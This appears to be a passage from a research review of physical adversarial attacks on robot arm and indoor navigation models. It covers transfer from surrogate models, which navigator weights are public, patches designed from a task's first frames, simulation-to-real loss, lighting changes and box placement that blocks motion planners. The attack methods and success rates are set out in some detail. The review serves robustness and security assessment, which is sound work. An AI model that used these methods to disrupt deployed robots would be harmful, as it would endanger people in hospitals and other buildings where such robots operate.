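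The attacker can also compensate for a target that is unlike the surrogate by using several surrogates. *ADVEDM* (2025) describes attacks that make a vision-language model overlook an object in a picture or see one that isn't there. The attacker used four encoders as surrogates, three from CLIP and one from SigLIP, and tested the pictures on commercial models whose encoders are secret, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.5. The two versions of the attack lost only about 20% and 30% of their success compared with a test in which the attacker knew part of the model. The test on commercial models used 100 ordinary photographs and no robot, and all of those models are now old.

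The attacker's goal also affects how much of an attack's effect is lost on an unseen model. The web attack needed one particular choice, which may partly explain why it worked so poorly across model families. In Lee and colleagues' test, changing from ResNet18 to Inception-v3 reduced failures by 11 points but visits to the bottle by 22. Similarly, a sofa that transfers well enough to get a robot lost may still be useless for sending it to a chosen room.

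### Why results on arms may not hold for navigation

Arm studies often test patches under easy conditions. The arm stands at a table, and the camera may be fixed above or beside it, so the patch appears at nearly the same angle in every frame. Lu and colleagues also chose the patch locations in advance so that the patch wouldn't hide the objects. A delivery robot approaches a sofa from across the room and then passes it, so its distance and angle to a patch on the sofa keep changing until the patch is out of view.

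Lee and colleagues measured the effect of viewing angle by comparing an optimised pattern on a flat surface with their bottle. The flat patch drew the gripper to itself in 73.0% of episodes when viewed almost face-on, but in only 10.6% when viewed at between 70 and 90 degrees. The bottle did better because some of its surface always faces the camera, but its success rate still fell from 78.0% to 34.2%. These are white-box results, so on an unseen model an object would lose effectiveness from the change of model as well as from the angle.

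An object also has to stay in view to keep affecting the robot. Lee and colleagues' bottle stays in view because it draws the gripper closer. When they optimised the bottle only to disturb the gripper's movements, it caused failure in 15.2% of episodes, compared with 81.8% for the version that attracts the gripper. They attribute this to the gripper recovering once the bottle was out of view. Furniture that makes a navigating robot turn away has the same weakness, because the wrong turn removes the furniture from view. An attack that makes the robot choose STOP avoids this problem because that single decision ends the episode, which may be why Liu, Huang and colleagues' attack on navigation relied on it.

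Arm tasks are also short. Each of Lee and colleagues' episodes lasted 60 steps and took place around the same few objects. Longer routes give a navigator more chances to correct a mistake, but they also make some mistakes more harmful. Xie and colleagues attacked objects at different positions in instructions that named several goals. Attacking the first one did the most harm to the rest of the journey, because the robot went to an area where the later goals were less likely to be. An arm that reaches for the wrong object is still close to the right one. Results from arms therefore may not always overstate the damage to navigators.

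VLA-Hijack doesn't carry over to navigation models in its present form. It works because a model that controls an arm has to find that arm in the camera image, but a delivery robot's forward-facing camera usually shows the corridor and not the robot. An attacker would need to target another task that every navigator has to do, such as recognising doorways or judging where the floor is clear.

The arm models are more closely related to one another than the navigators are. Several descend from OpenVLA, and most learned or practised the same LIBERO tasks. The navigators HAMT, VLMaps and MapGPT differ in how they represent a building, what they trained on and how they choose a move. If a robot's maker has adapted a public model, the arm results give good reason to worry that an attacker who downloads the original could do serious damage without seeing the product. For a robot with unrelated software,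 the steep drop in AdvOF's effect from one agent to another is more relevant. Testing Yang and colleagues' furniture on a second navigator trained on R2R, and then on one that wasn't, would separate the effect of shared training from that of shared design.

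## What a real attacker could know and change

Whether an attacker could realistically have full access to a robot's model depends on the robot, and the weights are only one of the things an attacker needs. The usual objection to white-box tests is that no real attacker would have the weights. Li and Jiang raise this objection about deployed robots in general, and Li and colleagues raise it about earlier attacks on navigation. But both teams ran their own attacks mainly on models whose weights outsiders can get.

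### Which weights are public

Li and Jiang used HAMT's official R2R weights, and Li and colleagues used the official checkpoints (saved weights) of SPOC and FLaRe. An attacker could compute gradients through any of these three navigators, so the black-box restriction in those tests was the researchers' choice. Of the models the two teams attacked, GPT-4V is the only one whose weights a real attacker would not have.

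Some navigators designed for real robots also seem to have public weights. *ViNT* (2023) presents a navigation model trained on hundreds of hours of data from many kinds of robot. Other developers can adapt it to a new task with a small amount of data, but they need the weights to do so. *Can Vision Foundation Models Navigate?* (2026) describes tests of ViNT and four similar models on two real robots, without further training. The testers must have had the weights of all five, though this is weaker evidence of public release than an official download.

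| Navigator | Weights | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| HAMT | Public | Li and Jiang used the official weights |
| SPOC and FLaRe | Public | Li and colleagues used the official checkpoints |
| MapGPT with Qwen3-VL | Public | Alibaba publishes Qwen3-VL's weights |
| MapGPT with GPT-4V | Closed | OpenAI keeps GPT-4V's weights secret |
| LM-Nav | Public in part | Its CLIP module is a public model |
| ViNT | Probably public | Other developers can fine-tune it |
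| GNM, NoMaD, NaviBridger and CrossFormer | Available to testers at least | *Can Vision Foundation Models Navigate?* covers all four |

These are research models, and many commercial ones are closed, as Li and Jiang point out. But a closed product may be built on a public model. If a company fine-tunes ViNT for its delivery robots and keeps the result secret, an attacker can still download the original and use it as a surrogate, as Lu and colleagues did with OpenVLA.

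### The robot, the building and the errand

An attacker who can't download the weights might buy the robot. If the model runs on board, only encryption or special hardware prevents the attacker from reading the weights. If the robot sends its images to the company's server, the attacker can't get the weights by buying one, but can repeatedly put it in front of an object, such as a sofa, and watch what it does. A leak from the manufacturer would be worse, because it would expose every robot that runs the same version.

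An attacker can usually learn about the building more easily than about the robot's navigation model. Yang and colleagues gave their attacker a full 3D model of the building, and software can now reconstruct a place in 3D from photographs. *Generating Transferable Adversarial Simulation Scenarios for Self-Driving via Neural Rendering* (Abeysirigoonawardena, Xie and colleagues, 2023) did this from pictures with known camera positions. Anyone could take such pictures in a hospital lobby. A private house or a secure factory is harder to photograph, but someone who can get in to place a sofa can probably take photographs too.

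The errand is also fairly easy to guess in some buildings. A hospital robot may make the same few trips all day, so a visitor sitting in the corridor for a morning could learn most of its destinations. The exact wording of a request is harder to find out. In the furniture attacks, the object was noticeably more effective when the attacker had several wordings to practise on.

For a robot running a closed model in a public building, the weights are probably the only part that a determined attacker would struggle to get. An attacker who targets a home robot running a public model can easily get the weights, but would struggle to learn about the inside of the home or change anything in it.

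### Seeing only the start of a task

An attacker may also have to act before seeing the whole task. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, studied this with robot arms. Their attacker sees only the first $K$ frames of a task, along with the arm's positions and actions, and uses them to design one fixed patch:

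$$p^* = \arg\max_{p \in P}\; L\big(s_{1:K},\, \hat s_{1:K}(p)\big).$$

Here $P$ is the set of allowed patches, $s_{1:K}$ is the arm's normal behaviour over the first $K$ frames, $\hat s_{1:K}(p)$ is its behaviour over those frames with patch $p$ in view, and $L$ measures how much harm the difference between the two does. An attacker with full observation would use all $T$ frames instead of the first $K$. In the test, the patch appears from frame $K+1$, so its effect is measured on frames the attacker never saw.

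The attacker places the patch in the small region of the last visible frame where the model's attention is highest. The attacker then adjusts the patch's colours to draw the model's attention away from the objects named in the instruction and to bend the arm's path sharply.

The table gives the share of tasks that OpenVLA failed in the four parts of LIBERO.

| Frames seen | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long | Average |
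|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 33.4% | 83.2% | 47.0% | 71.0% | 58.7% |
| 20 | 70.4% | 86.4% | 60.2% | 73.8% | 72.7% |
| 30 | 73.8% | 90.7% | 72.8% | 86.6% | 81.0% |
| 40 | 72.4% | 89.7% | 71.7% | 89.1% | 80.7% |

The tasks have limits of 220 to 520 steps, so ten frames is at most 5% of the time allowed. With ten frames, the best of three older methods averaged a 34% failure rate. These rates include tasks that OpenVLA would have failed anyway, and in separate tests by Han and colleagues it failed 23.5% of tasks with no picture in view. The older methods therefore had little effect when the picture was visible so briefly, while the new one had a considerable effect.

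Wang, Han and colleagues call full observation a theoretical upper bound, but they compare it with their method only on computing time. A patch based on the whole task took 351 to 783 seconds to make, and one based on 30 frames took 47 to 53. They don't report how often the arm failed when the attacker had seen the whole task, so the study doesn't show how much the missing frames weaken the attack. The averages level off after 30 frames, perhaps because the attacker has seen enough by then, or because an attacker who watches for longer has less of the task left to disrupt. Wang, Han and colleagues give the second explanation for the slight declines on the shorter tasks.

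Their attacker still knows a lot about the model, including its attention maps and gradients. They call this grey-box access and note that the method doesn't cover fully black-box models. The simulator also makes the patch appear as soon as the attacker has seen enough, but a real attacker would need most of a minute to compute it and then more time to print it and put it up. The arm might have finished by then, so the attacker would probably have to watch one run and disrupt a later one.

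An attacker also learns less from the start of a navigation task than from the start of a robot arm's task. An arm's first camera frame usually shows the whole table, including the objects it will need. Someone watching a delivery robot leave a lobby hasn't yet seen the corridor where a sofa placed by the attacker might affect it.

### Whether secrecy is a defence

Kerckhoffs' principle, which Auguste Kerckhoffs set out for military ciphers in 1883, is that a system's security should depend only on a secret that is easy to replace, such as a key.

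Secret weights protect a robot less well than a secret cryptographic key would. Every robot of the same version carries or uses the same weights, and if they leak, the company can replace them only by training a new model. Even that may not help much, because models trained on similar data often share weaknesses.

Secrecy still makes attacks harder. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities*, used only queries to design a small textured ball that disrupts robot arms. The search took about a week on a data-centre graphics processor and needed 1,000 attempts under attack for each pairing of model and task. In a simulator this is only slow, but anyone who tried to make a hospital's delivery robot repeat its errands 1,000 times would attract attention well before finishing.

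Both arguments are sound. Secrecy affects how likely an attack is, while Kerckhoffs' principle concerns how much damage to expect if one happens.

Under this principle, a developer should run white-box tests before release and treat the damage they reveal as damage that could happen in use. The developer has the weights, so lack of access is no reason to skip these tests. Encrypting the weights and withholding action probabilities from customers are still worthwhile because they make attacks slower and more expensive. But a developer shouldn't record a weakness as fixed just because outsiders can't yet see it.

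A hospital or other buyer can't verify that a manufacturer has kept its weights secret, but it can ask which public models the product is built on and for the results of the manufacturer's own white-box tests. The buyer also controls things the manufacturer doesn't, such as who can leave furniture in a corridor and who notices when the robot stops in the wrong place.

A regulator could require manufacturers to give an independent tester the weights in confidence, which would allow white-box tests without publishing the model. The regulator would have to specify a perturbation budget and an acceptable loss of performance. If it allowed no loss, probably none of the navigators that researchers have attacked so far would pass. It would also have reason to treat a robot with public weights as more exposed than one whose weights an attacker would have to break in to get, because public weights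 take less effort to obtain.

### From the simulator to a real room

An attacker who knew everything about the model and the building would still have to make the object. Printers and paints don't reproduce every colour exactly, cameras alter colours again, and real lighting differs from simulated lighting. These problems limit both what the attacker can do and what they know.

Abeysirigoonawardena and colleagues measured this loss with a small radio-controlled car that drove itself around a track in an indoor room. They had trained its driving policy themselves, so they knew it completely. From photographs of the room they trained a neural radiance field (NeRF), a learned renderer that can draw the scene from new positions and report gradients. They then optimised the colours of an added object over the whole drive:

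$$\max_\theta \sum_t e(x_t) \quad\text{where}\quad x_{t+1} = f\big(x_t,\ \pi(h_\theta(x_t))\big).$$

Here $x_t$ is the car's position and heading, and $e(x_t)$ is its distance from the centre of the road. The renderer $h_\theta$ produces the camera image when the object has colours $\theta$, the policy $\pi$ sets the steering, and $f$ gives the car's next position and heading. The loss therefore measures the car's path, unlike a loss that only counts missed detections.

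They tried the same approach in CARLA, a driving simulator that stood in for the real world. They added two small cars and three fire hydrants and also optimised their positions. The table gives the total distance from the road's centre, so higher numbers mean a more effective attack.

| Test | No attack | Random colours, in the test scene | Optimised, in the learned renderer | Optimised, in the test scene |
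|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA, straight on | 1,166 | 1,193 | 2,347 | 1,702 |
| CARLA, right turn | 1,315 | 1,476 | 4,105 | 2,101 |
| CARLA, left turn | 1,448 | 1,158 | 4,125 | 2,240 |
| Small car, pattern added to the camera feed | 48 | 46 | 157 | 248 |
| Small car, pattern shown on a monitor | 48 | 47 | 157 | 76 |

Between 28% and 45% of the increase remained when the attack was moved from the learned renderer to CARLA, assuming an unattacked car drives equally well in both. Abeysirigoonawardena and colleagues attribute the loss to visual flaws in the learned renderer.

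The last two rows isolate the effect of the physical display. When software inserted the pattern into the real camera's images, the car's total error rose by 200. When a real monitor displayed the pattern beside the track, it rose by only 28. Abeysirigoonawardena and colleagues suspect that the monitor changed the pattern's appearance. The 28 is very uncertain, because the results of the five attacks had a standard deviation of 48. Still, the pattern on the monitor occasionally sent the car off the track, which none of the random patterns did.

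The attack by Yang, Liu and colleagues lost much less of its effect when moved from simulation to a real robot. They 3D-printed their ball, which has a radius of 3 centimetres, and placed it in the workspace of a two-armed robot. They tested two models, RDT and π0, on five tasks and calculated that the attack kept 81.4% of its simulated effect on RDT and 82.2% on π0. The table compares the averages for these tasks on a tidy desk in simulation and on the real robot.

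| Model and setting | Success without the ball | Success with the ball | Fall in points | Fall as a share of normal success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RDT, simulated | 58.0% | 26.6% | 31.4 | 54% |
| RDT, real | 43.2% | 17.6% | 25.6 | 59% |
| π0, simulated | 75.8% | 37.2% | 38.6 | 51% |
| π0, real | 60.2% | 28.4% | 31.8 | 53% |

The 81% and 82% figures compare drops in success rate, measured in percentage points. The real robot succeeded less often even without the ball, so its success rate had less room to fall. Relative to the robot's normal success rate, the ball did slightly more harm in reality than in simulation, so the reported loss of nearly a fifth of the attack's effect may have little to do with printing or lighting.

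The test compared the ball with no ball, rather than with a plain one, so some of the failures could have come from having any unfamiliar ball on the desk. In simulation, the ball's effect roughly halved when it was visible to one of the robot's three cameras instead of all three.

Other teams have also successfully attacked real robot arms with printed objects. Wang, Han and colleagues placed an 18-centimetre patch facing an overhead camera, and the arm's success rate fell from 72% to 12% on one task and from 58% to 8% on another, over 50 trials per condition. Lee and colleagues varied the lighting while optimising a cube and a cylinder, tested each 30 times on a real arm, and concluded that the attack still worked.

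*Enhancing Visual Task-Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models via Closed-Loop Optimization* (2026) describes an attack with a harder goal, making an arm pick up a watch when its instruction was to pick up a toy bee. The patch hung on a wall and was corrected for colour and viewing angle. It worked in 8 of 15 trials, compared with 4 of 15 for an older method, a difference that could be due to chance.

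There is nothing comparable for robots that find their way around buildings. Eight of the attacks described so far target indoor navigators: the repainted furniture, AdvNav, the lighting attack, the television patch, the noise of Ying and colleagues, the repainted rooms of 2020, AdvOF and PINA. None of them was tested on a real robot. These eight cover most of the evidence on whole indoor journeys, but the list is incomplete, since Wang and colleagues also mention laser attacks on navigation agents in their survey.

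Chen, Tu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test their television patch in physical experiments. They suggest printing it on transparent paper with a laser printer. They also show that its appearance varies across three renderers, so it would presumably look different again on a real television.

The nearest real tests used small vehicles, including the car on the indoor track and the camera-guided robot for which Pan and colleagues printed a patch. *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) tested misleading signs on a real robotic vehicle, but those signs work because the model reads the text on them.

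A test in a real building would also need many runs without an attack. The five navigators in *Can Vision Foundation Models Navigate?* often collided with things and confused places that look alike, even without an attack. If a robot gets lost near a repainted sofa, a few trials won't show whether the repainting caused it.

### Attacks that need little knowledge of the model

Some attacks avoid the printing problem by changing something simpler than a texture. The lighting attack needs only a lamp, although its strongest version also needs an improbably busy attacker. On SPOC's object search, Li and colleagues limited how often the light could change:

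| Light switches per episode | ASR |
|---|---|
| None, constant brightness found by search | 60.38% |
| 1 | 63.21% |
| 2 | 63.21% |
| 3 | 65.09% |
| Unlimited | 96.23% |

A person at a light switch could change the brightness three times, but doing so added less than five points to the effect of a badly chosen constant brightness. The attacker in the last row can change the brightness at every step.

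An attacker can also ignore perception and put something in the way. In *Occluding the Solution Space* (2026), Tang, Hao and colleagues stop robot arms from reaching their goals by placing a few small boxes. Their attacker knows the arm's dimensions and joints, which are public, and can see the scene and the goal. The attacker never queries the motion planner, the software that looks for a path without collisions. The method works as follows:

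1. The attacker samples 15,000 positions in which the arm touches nothing.
2. For every small cube of space, the attacker adds up how often the arm occupies it. Positions where the arm has plenty of clearance and can move freely count for more.
3. The attacker puts 5-centimetre boxes where the totals are highest between the start and the goal, keeping at least 10 centimetres from both.

Tang and colleagues tested three planners in three scenes, 500 times for each combination. Five boxes placed using only the arm's geometry reduced the planners' success to zero in all nine combinations. Five boxes placed at random left it between 73% and 99%, so clutter alone doesn't explain the result. Choosing the positions by repeatedly querying a planner was less effective than using the arm's geometry, and left success between 37% and 75%. Each planner had one five-second attempt, so a success rate of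 zero doesn't prove that there was no path.

The same boxes stopped learned models that have no separate planner. OpenVLA failed every trial with three boxes. π0.5 succeeded in 14.2% of trials with three boxes and in none with five. On a real arm, the planner handled one box but failed consistently with three or five, though Tang and colleagues don't give success rates for that test.

An attacker could block a delivery robot, or force it to detour, by leaving a trolley across a narrow corridor. The attacker would need to know roughly how wide the robot is and which way it goes, and keeping the model's weights secret would offer no protection. But staff would see the trolley and could move it. The trolley also couldn't send the robot to a room the attacker chose, as a repainted sofa might.
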